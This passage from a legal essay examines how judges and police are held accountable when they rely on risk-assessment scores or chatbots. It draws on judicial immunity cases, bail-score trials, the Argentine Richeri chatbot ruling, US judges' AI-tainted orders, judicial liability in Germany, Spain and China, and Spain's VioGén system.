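Loomis could not have won damages from Horne. The modern rule on judicial immunity comes from *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). In 1971 an Indiana mother asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda, whom she described as "somewhat retarded". Stump signed the petition without holding a hearing, telling Linda or appointing anyone to represent her. Linda went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned that she had been sterilised after she married and could not become pregnant.

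She sued, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Stump was immune. A judge loses immunity only for an act that is not judicial, or for acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Error, malice and exceeding one's authority are not enough. An act is judicial if judges normally perform it and the parties were dealing with the judge as a judge. The Court found that Stump's act was judicial and that he did not clearly lack jurisdiction, since his court had broad jurisdiction and no Indiana law had taken this kind of petition away from it.

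Sentencing is clearly a judicial act, so a judge who copied a sentence from a risk score without opening the file would also be immune. In *Demoran v. Witt* (1986), the federal appeals court for several western states extended this immunity to probation officers who prepare background reports for sentencing. Where courts follow that rule, an offender cannot get damages from an officer who entered twelve arrests instead of two.

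Suing the developer is also difficult. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a bail score after a man released under New Jersey's bail system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

Immunity from suit does not protect judges from prosecution. Mark Ciavarella, a juvenile court judge in Pennsylvania, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2011 over payments connected with private detention centres where he had sent children. The court hearing the families' damages claims still gave him immunity for his actions in the courtroom. Some other countries also make it a crime for a judge to knowingly give an unjust ruling, but in the United States a judge who honestly trusts a score, or lazily copies it, commits no obvious crime.

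### Discipline and elections

The Wisconsin Judicial Commission investigates complaints about judges, and the state supreme court can reprimand, suspend or remove them. Misconduct includes a wilful breach of the judicial ethics code and a wilful or persistent failure to perform official duties. A single mistaken sentence is normally a matter for appeal. A judge who always followed COMPAS might well face discipline if he said so, but would otherwise be very hard to catch.

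Wisconsin's trial judges also face an election every six years, often without an opponent. Voters can vote a judge out without proving anything, but the mistakes they hear about are usually those where a judge released someone who then committed a serious crime. A murder may be on the news for weeks. Voters rarely hear about a judge imprisoning someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody can show that he would have.

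California voters removed Judge Aaron Persky in 2018 over a six-month jail sentence for sexual assault, although the state's judicial conduct commission had cleared him and a probation officer had recommended a short jail term. *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), by Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, found that Pennsylvania judges gave longer sentences as their re-election approached. Elections can sanction judges, but they mostly push them towards severity, and a judge facing re-election has little reason to question a high risk score.

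### How judges respond to scores

The best evidence on whether judges defer to scores comes from bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second step turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. Court commissioners make the decisions, though most of the research papers call them judges.

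From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the PSA in a random half of cases. Staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the case number determined whether commissioners received the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and others. In every case, commissioners had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

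*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when they had not seen it and about 75.5% when they had. Their decisions were no more accurate with the PSA. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well without it.

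A newer trial in four Utah counties had a similar result, although judges there are generally harsher than the PSA. They decide from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for 9,855 cases. When the recommendation was release, judges who had not seen it required cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for judges who had seen it.

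| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without seeing the recommendation | 70% | 42% |
| Agreement after seeing it | 75.5% | 48% |
| Usual disagreement | PSA harsher | Judge harsher |

In both places the recommendation changed about six decisions in a hundred, and officials still rejected it in large numbers. This doesn't look like widespread automation bias. Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against new crime, and for many weightings Imai and colleagues could not tell which group of judges did better.

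The effect is larger for people with high scores. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the final report on Dane County, looked at people who scored five out of six for new crime. Commissioners required cash bail from 55% of them with the PSA and 42% without it. If the PSA never made a commissioner more lenient towards someone in this group, the share of those bail orders that it caused is

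(55 − 42) / 55 ≈ 24%.

About one in four of these people therefore had to find bail money because of the score, but the files don't show which ones. Each person in the group could show only a 24% chance that the score made the difference, too low to meet even the "more likely than not" standard.

The trial found no change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Griffin and colleagues think the PSA probably did not distinguish risk well in Dane County, and estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. Before it had these findings, the county started printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

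In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. For example, judges were more lenient towards young offenders than the score recommended, perhaps because they considered young offenders less blameworthy even if more likely to reoffend. The study found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. A 2019 version reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

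### The score as cover

Automation bias makes a judge believe a score too readily. A judge can also follow a recommendation without believing it, because the decision will be easier to defend if something goes wrong. Both lead to the same ruling, but better training would help only with automation bias.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of the second in Kentucky. Judges there already saw risk scores when they set bail. From June 2011, they also received recommendations, but only in cases below a certain score (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

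The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so Albright suggests that it reduced their liability for mistakes. Since judges are immune from suit, liability here must mean criticism and lost elections. Suppose a judge sees a 10% chance that a defendant will commit a serious crime if released. She rates the damage to her career if that happens at 20 points, and the trouble of detaining him unnecessarily at 1.5 points. The expected damage from releasing him is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, so she detains him. If a recommendation to release him would halve the blame she faces, the expected damage falls to 1 point and she releases him, though her view of his risk is the same.

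Albright did not observe judges' motives, and judges might also follow a recommendation because it is a convenient default. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more cautiously that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". The cover that recommendations give judges may also be uneven, because Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

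These results conflict with the most recent review of the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They do not discuss Albright's study. They also state that officials in Dane County followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but in the figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues, 70% is how often officials who had not seen the PSA made decisions that agreed with it.

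The studies conflict partly because they measure effects differently. If 20% of marginal defendants in Kentucky had received lenient bail before, a 35% increase would bring the figure to 27%, a rise of seven percentage points, which is close to the results in Dane County and Utah. The studies still disagree about whether the effect lasts. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that Kentucky judges drifted back towards their old habits, which fits the decline in Virginia but makes lasting cover less likely.

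The evidence is also mixed on whether judges should depart from risk scores. In Dane County, officials made better decisions than the PSA recommended. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which only some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Others gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The duty in *Loomis* to think independently may therefore protect some defendants and harm others.

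### Two readings of judicial immunity

Defenders of judicial immunity argue that the threat of lawsuits would distort judges' decisions, an argument the Supreme Court accepted for prosecutors in *Imbler*. Risk scores make this argument stronger. If judges could be sued over their sentences, following the score would be the obvious defence, and a judge who departed from it would have to justify herself in court. The threat of damages would then give judges more reason to follow the score and discourage the independent judgment that *Loomis* requires. On this view, an appeal court should deal with a wrong sentence, because it can change the sentence without punishing the judge.

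Justice Lewis Powell made the opposing argument in his dissent in *Stump*. He accepted that immunity can be fair when the injured person has another way to vindicate her rights, but Stump's secret approval had left Linda Sparkman with no chance to appeal before the operation. Loomis was able to appeal, but he lost largely because the judge said the score had made no difference, and nobody could test that statement. On this reading, judges have a duty to think independently but face no penalty for ignoring it if they give other reasons for the sentence.

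The first argument is persuasive about damages, but it assumes that appeals work, and appeals over risk scores mostly don't. A court system could improve these appeals without changing immunity by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the score. An appeal court could then see whether the sentence had changed, and ask for reasons if it had. This would be fairly easy in a state like Utah, where judges already enter their bail decisions online. Some judges might keep their provisional sentence to avoid questions, even when the score gave them a good reason to reconsider.

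## Judges who let a chatbot write rulings

In June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri of Esquel, Argentina, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing from it. Four months later an appeal court annulled the conviction because Richeri's judgment contained a line left over from a chatbot's reply. The highest court of the province, Chubut, has since reversed the annulment, and there is no report of any penalty for Richeri.

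The case against Payalef rested mostly on recordings from security cameras near the flat. A police officer recognised Payalef in the recordings, and a forensic expert compared them with photographs of him and his grey Renault Clio. His lawyer, Horacio Hernández, asked Richeri to reject the recordings and the expert's report. He complained that nobody had shown how the police extracted the video, and that the report carried a later date than the one announced to the defence. He also argued that a resemblance meant little in Esquel, where, he said, 43% of residents were directly descended from the Mapuche, an indigenous people.

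Richeri ruled in part IV of his judgment that the recordings and the report were valid evidence. A line just above the heading of part IV translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

### Why the appeal court annulled the conviction

The three appeal judges noticed the line while checking Richeri's answers to Hernández, who had not raised it. They based much of their reasoning in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) on rules that the province's highest court had adopted that April, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). The rules let judges use a chatbot to help draft or summarise documents, but judges must check its output, protect personal data and make every decision themselves.

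Richeri had signed the judgment with the chatbot's message still in it, so at best he had checked it badly. Part IV also named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had given their names to the chatbot. He had not disclosed using a chatbot, so nobody knew which program he had used or what he had asked it to do.

The lack of disclosure mattered most. Richeri might have written part IV himself and asked the chatbot to tidy it, which fits the word "re-edited" better, but the judges could not rule out that he had let the chatbot decide whether the evidence was valid. One of them suspected that Richeri had removed the citations to make the text look like his own. Without the citations, Payalef could not check the legal sources behind the decision. The same judge searched the record of the oral verdict for independent reasons and found only a remark that the evidence was valid.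 He also wondered whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier convictions, which could have biased its answer.

The court ordered a new trial before a different judge. No new sentence could exceed the first, and prosecutors could not show videos they had failed to show at the original trial. Because the case depended on those recordings, Payalef would have had a much better chance of acquittal.

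Judge Carina Estefanía admitted that the court would never have discovered the use of a chatbot without the leftover line. A conviction could therefore be overturned because a judge who only wanted help with his prose copied carelessly, even though it would have stood if he had delegated the whole decision and deleted that line.

### Why the highest court reversed the annulment

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under Chubut law, a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity violated a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm, and the highest court found neither. It held that an appeal court reviews a judge's reasons, not how the judge produced them. A judge's deliberations are secret,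 and he does not have to list the materials he used. The AI rules are binding, but breaking them does not by itself invalidate a judgment.

The court added that the judge who signs a ruling is entirely responsible for it. In this case, that formal responsibility helped protect the ruling from challenge. Because Richeri had signed the judgment, the court treated its reasons as his and saw no need to establish who had written them.

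There are good arguments for this result. If the reasons in part IV are legally sound, a new trial would put the victims and witnesses through the case again for little benefit. If they are unsound, Payalef can challenge them on appeal like any other bad reasons. But he was entitled to have a judge decide his case, and sound reasons do not prove that a judge did. The chat history, if it survived, might have shown whether one did, but on the court's reasoning Payalef has no right to see it. His position is similar to that of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, who had to accept the judge's word that a risk score had made no difference.

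The court sent the case back for a new panel of appeal judges to consider Hernández's original arguments. There is no report of their decision, so the conviction stands for now.

### Discipline and prosecution in Esquel

The appeal court had also asked the highest court, which supervises the province's judges, to investigate Richeri's use of the chatbot. That request was still open in July, when *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) discussed the case in a law journal. Richeri was still trying criminal cases in September (El Chubut, *Juez Richeri condenó a hombre por abusar de su sobrina*, 2026).

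In November, the province's judicial council found no misconduct in a separate complaint against him and closed the file, according to Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026). Three lawyers had accused him of selling online courses on litigation, making improper posts on social media and failing to step aside from a case, among other things. The newspaper does not list misuse of the chatbot among the accusations, so the council does not seem to have cleared him of it.

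A disciplinary case over the chatbot should be easier to prove than the case for annulment. The highest court would need to find only that Richeri broke a binding rule, not that he harmed Payalef. The leftover line is strong evidence that he didn't check the text properly. It would be harder to show that he delegated the decision, especially if he can refuse to explain himself by citing the secrecy of his deliberations. The court did not say whether that secrecy also protects a judge from his own disciplinary authority.

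There is no report of a criminal case either. Article 269 of Argentina's Criminal Code punishes a judge who rules against the express terms of the law, or who supports a ruling with false facts or false decisions. If the ruling is a criminal conviction, the judge faces three to fifteen years in prison. A precedent that a chatbot invented sounds like a false decision, but the offence requires intent, so a judge who believed the precedent was real would have a defence. In Richeri's case, part IV contained no citations that could be false.

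### Neals, Wingate and their staff

In June 2025, Julien Neals, a US federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained quotations that do not appear in the cases he cited. The following month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order referred to people who had nothing to do with the case and misquoted the law he was blocking. Both judges withdrew their rulings after the parties pointed out the errors.

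Neither judge initially explained what caused the errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both in October 2025 and argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers who appear before them, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both judges then admitted that their staff had used AI.

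Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. According to FedScoop, he wrote that the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of his chambers and the law school. He had told staff about his ban on AI only verbally, but Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors* reports that he has now put it in writing.

Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information in the court file. He called the result "a draft that should have never been docketed", according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. It was an early version that had not gone through the usual review by several lawyers.

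Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out the judge's own part. Only a judge, not an intern or a clerk, can decide a motion or issue an order that blocks a state law. If Neals had looked up the quotations, or asked someone to do so, he would have found the problem whatever the intern had used. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama case about invented citations, a federal judge punished two lawyers who had put their names to a colleague's work without checking it. By that standard, judges are responsible for errors in the rulings they sign, even when the errors came from a staff member's secret use of ChatGPT.

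No sanction against Neals or Wingate has been reported. Judicial immunity prevents the parties from suing them for damages. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, and a council of judges can issue a reprimand or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases. Only Congress can remove the judge, by impeachment. The judge who screens complaints may dismiss one that directly concerns the merits of a ruling, so an objection to a false quotation could easily fail. A complaint that a judge habitually signs drafts without reading them would have a better chance.

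Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought Neals had drawn the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. They have a point, since Neals already had a ban and the intern ignored it. A stricter ban may reduce chatbot use, but it also gives staff a stronger reason to hide any use from the judge who has to check their work.

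### Clerks, chatbots and disclosure

Judges have long signed rulings that other people drafted, and Giammalva Bonfigli uses this practice to question the appeal court's reasoning in Esquel. If a clerk can draft a ruling without violating a defendant's right to a lawful judge, it is not obvious why a chatbot cannot. A clerk knows the file, works under supervision and can be disciplined, while a chatbot may invent a case and is not accountable to anyone. But some judges sign their clerks' drafts without reading them, and a careful judge could check a chatbot's text line by line. Giammalva Bonfigli therefore thinks courts should ask, regardless of who or what drafted the text, whether anyone can verify that the judge critically reviewed it.

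The American cases support this view. Neals received AI text through an intern and Wingate through a clerk, so having a human drafter did not protect either judge from a chatbot's mistakes. A judge in that position may not know that the draft contains AI text to check.

Disclosure makes verification easier. A Colombian judge ruled that an autistic boy should not have to pay part of the cost of his therapies. He attached the questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers, so anyone could compare them with the ruling. The Constitutional Court chose the case for review because he had used ChatGPT, and in decision T-323/2024 it upheld his use of it, subject to conditions. His openness therefore brought him scrutiny that a more secretive judge would have avoided. Unless courts also check some rulings at random, a duty to disclose mostly affects judges who are already careful.

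El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child in which the defence found a draft judgment in the digital court file before closing arguments. The draft contained an evaluation of the evidence and an eighteen-year prison sentence, and it showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court stepped in to protect the defendant's right to an impartial trial. A conviction drafted before his lawyer had finished arguing would be a problem whoever wrote it, so he did not have to prove what a chatbot had contributed.

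India's Supreme Court has been stricter than the court in Chubut. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh relied on judgments that an AI tool had invented. The state's High Court left the order in place because it thought the legal result was right. When the case reached the Supreme Court in early 2026, the justices warned that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error. But no court or council appears to have suspended or removed a judge in 2026 over a ruling that a chatbot helped write.

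### Countries that prosecute judges for their rulings

Unlike the United States, Germany, Spain and China all have a general offence of giving an unjust ruling.

| | Germany | Spain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Criminal Code, section 339 | Criminal Code, articles 446 and 447 | Criminal Law, article 399 |
| Fault | Intent, including its weakest form | Knowledge under article 446; gross carelessness or inexcusable ignorance under article 447 | Intent, and in criminal cases a corrupt or personal motive |
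| Penalty | One to five years in prison | Article 446: up to four years in prison for an unjust criminal conviction, and a long ban from office. Article 447: a ban of two to six years | Usually up to five years in prison, and more than ten in the worst criminal cases |
| Who can prosecute | Public prosecutors | Public prosecutors, the injured person or any Spanish citizen | State prosecutors |

### Germany: bending the law

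Section 339 punishes a judge who bends the law in favour of one party or against another. It can be enough that the judge thinks her ruling may well be unlawful and accepts that possibility, even if she does not want an unjust result. But Germany's Federal Court of Justice reads the section narrowly and requires a serious, conscious departure from the law, so a ruling that no competent lawyer would defend is not enough on its own.

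German prosecutors must investigate when there is sufficient suspicion of a crime, but convictions under section 339 are rare. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice upheld a two-year suspended sentence for Christian Dettmar, a family judge in Weimar who had banned mask requirements at two schools during the pandemic. He had helped bring the case about and lined up experts who supported the result he wanted. German judges lose their office if they are sentenced to a year or more in prison for an intentional crime, and this applies to a sentence under section 339 even if it is suspended.

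A judge who copies a chatbot's answer because she trusts it would normally be safe from prosecution, since she believes she is applying the law, even if she is very careless. It would be different if she knowingly let the chatbot decide. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice dealt with a guardianship judge who had approved physical restraints for care-home residents without seeing them, although the law required it, and had faked records of the hearings. Many of the restraints may have been justified, but he was still guilty, because deliberately skipping a hearing can create a real danger of a wrong decision. A judge who never opened the file and signed a chatbot's ruling as her own reasoning would be in a fairly similar position. No such prosecution has come to light.

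The need to prove intent also affects compensation. Under the German Civil Code, a person harmed by a judgment can generally recover damages, normally from the state, only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime. If the judge was only careless, the person usually gets nothing by this route.

This standard has protected much worse judges than those who rely too heavily on software. West German courts did not convict a single judge of the Nazi People's Court for bending the law, partly because they demanded proof that the judges had known their death sentences were unlawful. A committed Nazi could say he had believed they were lawful. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice acknowledged that the courts had failed.

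### Spain: gross carelessness

Article 447 of the Spanish code comes closest to covering uncritical use of a chatbot, because a judge can violate it through gross carelessness, without knowing that the ruling is unjust. But the ruling must be manifestly unjust, which roughly means that no reasonable reading of the law could support it.

Suppose a judge asks a chatbot how long a suspect can be held before trial. It answers four years, but the legal limit is two, and the judge keeps the suspect in prison for the extra time without checking the statute. This would probably be an offence under Article 447, because the ruling has no legal basis and any judge could have checked it in a minute. If the chatbot had instead invented three precedents for a result that real precedents also support, the judge would have been just as careless, but the ruling would not be manifestly unjust. Article 447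 would probably not cover Richeri's judgment either, since there was a reasonable argument for admitting the evidence.

Prosecutions of judges are rare in Spain too, and the best-known ones concern deliberate wrongdoing. In 2012 the Supreme Court imposed an eleven-year ban from office on Baltasar Garzón, an investigating judge famous for pursuing the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. It convicted him under article 446 for authorising recordings of jailed corruption suspects talking to their lawyers. A lawyer whose conversations had been recorded started the case, and the public prosecutors argued for an acquittal.

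A private citizen can therefore have a judge convicted even if prosecutors are unwilling to act, which would be nearly impossible in the United States. But someone with a grudge or a political motive can use the same procedure. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Garzón's conviction was arbitrary and that Spain had not given him an impartial tribunal.

### China: responsibility for life

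China's Supreme People's Court set out rules for AI in the country's courts in a December 2022 opinion. AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is only for reference, and the people who decide the case bear judicial responsibility. Users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. The rule in Chubut is similar, but Chinese courts have a broader system for enforcing theirs.

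Since 2015, Chinese judges have been responsible for life for the quality of the cases they handle, even after they retire or change jobs. Liability requires fault. Judges face sanctions if they deliberately break the law, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. They are not penalized for reasonable disagreements about the law or for evidence that emerges later. Penalties range from a warning to dismissal, and judges can be prosecuted if their conduct was a crime.

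A judge who sincerely trusted a chatbot would not be guilty under article 399, because it requires intent. Discipline for gross negligence is more likely. Copying the software's answer without checking it could well count as gross negligence if it sent an innocent person to prison, because the 2022 opinion makes it hard for a judge to argue that he thought the answer was final. Prosecutors might also use article 397, a general offence for officials who neglect their duties and cause heavy losses. But if the copied judgment turned out to be correct, these rules would offer little basis for a penalty.

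It is hard to tell how often Chinese courts convict judges over their rulings. Prosecutors have reported investigating well over a thousand judicial staff a year for abuses of office, but that figure includes police and prison officers, and offences such as torturing people for confessions.

The strongest argument for lifelong responsibility is that wrongful convictions often take a long time to discover. In 1996 Inner Mongolia executed Huugjilt, an 18-year-old factory worker, for a murder he had not committed. A court cleared him in 2014, and two years later the authorities announced that they had held 27 officials responsible, including police, prosecutors and court staff. If responsibility had ended with a transfer or retirement, many of them could not have been held to account. Most still received only warnings or marks on their records, which is much milder than the phrase "responsible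 for life" suggests.

Judges may also protect themselves from the threat by referring a difficult case to their court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges who decide it without hearing the trial. They can also follow the software. The 2022 opinion encourages courts to use programs that warn when a ruling departs from the results of similar cases. If a judge ignores a warning and a higher court later finds the ruling wrong, the warning is evidence against him, whereas following it lets him at least show that he ruled as other judges had.

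Suppose a judge is 70% sure the program is wrong about a case. He expects a penalty of 10 points if he departs from its recommendation and is mistaken, but only 2 points if he follows it and is mistaken. His expected penalty is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for departing and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points for following, so he is safer following a recommendation he thinks is probably wrong. The 2022 opinion leaves Chinese judges free to disregard the software, but that freedom is worth less if they expect a heavier penalty for mistakes made against its advice.

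The threat can also expose judges to public and political pressure. In 2001 Mo Zhaojun, a judge in Guangdong province, ordered an elderly couple to repay a debt. They said the creditor had forced them to sign the note at knifepoint, but they had no evidence and had not reported it to the police. After they lost, they killed themselves with pesticide outside the courthouse. The police then investigated and confirmed their story. Prosecutors charged Mo with neglect of duty, although he had applied the ordinary rules of evidence. Two courts acquitted him, but he had already spent time in custody.

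Mo's case came before the 2015 rules, which would probably protect a judge who had weighed the evidence properly. But Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a judge who issues an unpopular ruling cannot be sure that an independent body will decide whether he was grossly negligent. Gross negligence is a reasonable standard for a judge who copies a chatbot's ruling without reading it. In a system with stronger guarantees of independence, it could provide a basis for discipline. Chubut seems to lack such a basis in practice, since its rules are mandatory but have no known penalty.

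## Spain: police risk scores and the duty of human review

A court can sometimes order the state to pay for harm caused by an official decision without finding any official guilty. In 2020 a Spanish court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €180,000 to the family of Stefany González Escarramán, whose husband had killed her a month after she asked the police for protection. The police had assessed the danger to her with VioGén, a system that scores how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. The court did not have to convict or even identify an officer to hold the ministry liable.

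### How VioGén works

The Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman and then answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the violence has escalated in the past six months. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that some answers count for more than others, including those about signs of jealousy or suicidal behaviour in the man.

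Police officers fill in the form, not the woman. *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* (Molina Sánchez, 2026) explains that officers must also look for witnesses, medical reports and criminal records, so the score depends heavily on how well they investigate.

The software then assigns one of five risk levels, and each level obliges the police to provide certain protection. The table shows the levels under rules from 2019. The last column gives the share of women who suffered further violence despite the protection for their level, according to a study that year led by Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén.

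| Risk level | Typical protection | Next assessment within | Further violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | Advice and emergency numbers | 90 days | 8.9% |
| Low | Follow-up calls | 60 days | 14.5% |
| Medium | Occasional patrols | 30 days | 18.7% |
| High | Frequent patrols and checks on the man's movements | 7 days | 22.4% |
| Extreme | Round-the-clock surveillance | 72 hours | 29.7% |

An officer who disagrees with the software can raise the risk level but not lower it. This is a sensible precaution, since underestimating the danger can lead to a death. But a higher level takes up more police time, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

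Officers accept the risk score about 95% of the time, according to officials the New York Times interviewed in 2024. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) attributes the same figure to an outside audit by the campaign group Eticas, which had only limited data. Nobody has published how many of the accepted scores a careful officer should have raised, so the figure does not prove that officers defer to the score too often.

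### The women who were killed

By 2024, former or current partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their scores. The New York Times found scores for 98 of the women in judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, and 55 of those women had scored at one of the two lowest risk levels.

However, about 83% of all active cases in 2024 were also classed as facing little risk. If the scores had no predictive value, about 81 of the 98 women would be expected to have been classed that way, but 55 were. The comparison is rough because it sets older scores against a single later count, but it suggests that VioGén can partly distinguish the more dangerous cases. The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also says killings are hard to predict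 because they are very rare, at about 0.03% of the women assessed.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it, and blamed the Viogén system for giving too little weight to psychological violence.

### What changed in 2025

On 30 June 2025, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) replaced the 2019 rules and several later ones. It introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, that alerts judges and prosecutors to cases that could become lethal. The new model removes the "not detected" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. A woman in González Escarramán's position should now start at "low" or above. That may not be enough, since several women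 killed in recent years had been rated "low".

By September 2026 the system held 111,166 active and supervised cases, Baena (2026) reported in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*. In October the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the system's algorithms after finding that only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk, according to López Quiroga (2026) in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. In November Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over a record of the system's technical faults, Sánchez (2026) reported in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*.

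On 1 December the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced new indicators that include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). Two days later, Borraz (2026) explained in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government would have to put them into use.

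### The killing of Stefany González Escarramán

On 17 September 2016, González Escarramán, 26, went to the Guardia Civil, which polices much of rural Spain, in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville. Her husband had punched her in the face and choked her, and an object he threw had hit their three-year-old son. A doctor recorded injuries to her neck, chest and left eye. She also said he had forced her to have sex. The officers recorded her risk as "not detected". The next day a judge refused her a protection order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record.

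Five days after she went to the police, her husband walked uninvited into her interview at a municipal office that helps abused women. Staff saw her turn pale, tremble and cry. The Guardia Civil were still in contact with that office on 10 October but did not change the assessment. Her husband killed her six days later. He received a 28-year sentence and took his own life in May 2020, according to Courthouse News.

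Her parents and children claimed compensation from the state. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021), a commentary by a Supreme Court judge, quotes much of the ruling that followed. The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim. It thought that the police assessment had not caused the death, and that the family could try claiming for a judicial error instead. Under Spanish law, they would first have needed a separate ruling that the judge had made an error.

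A dissenting opinion in the Council listed what the officers could have done, none of which required understanding the algorithm. They could have interviewed the husband's mother, who had seen the assault and tried to separate the couple, and talked to the neighbours. They could also have asked the Dominican Republic for his criminal record, because González Escarramán had said that he tried to kill his first wife there.

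On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, the court that hears many claims against ministries, largely adopted the dissent. It accepted that the police score did not bind the judge, but held that the score gave her useful specialist information. It also held that the police response had to go beyond collecting data for an automated system. The officers had missed the risk, and protection might have prevented the murder.

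It is unclear whether the officers or VioGén made the mistake in the score. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm returned "low" and the officers recorded "not detected" without further enquiries. According to the New York Times, VioGén itself assigned the lowest level. If del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers did not trust the software too much but lowered a score that the rules allowed them only to raise. According to the dissent, there was no trace of the completed forms, although the court was satisfied that the officers had followed the required steps. The court could award compensation without deciding whose mistake the score was, but a prosecutor or disciplinary body would have had to decide.

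### Liability without a guilty officer

Spain's constitution gives people a right to compensation for harm that results from the operation of public services. The claimant must prove that:

1. she suffered a real, measurable harm that the law did not require her to bear;
2. the harm is attributable to a public body; and
3. the public body's act or omission caused it.

The state is not liable for harm caused by force majeure, an event beyond its control. Claimants do not have to prove fault, and the right covers harm from a service that worked normally. The idea is that the public, which benefits from the service, should share the cost when it injures someone. This is much easier for a claimant than US law, under which Jason Killinger must prove that the city of Reno had an unlawful custom or seriously failed to train its officers.

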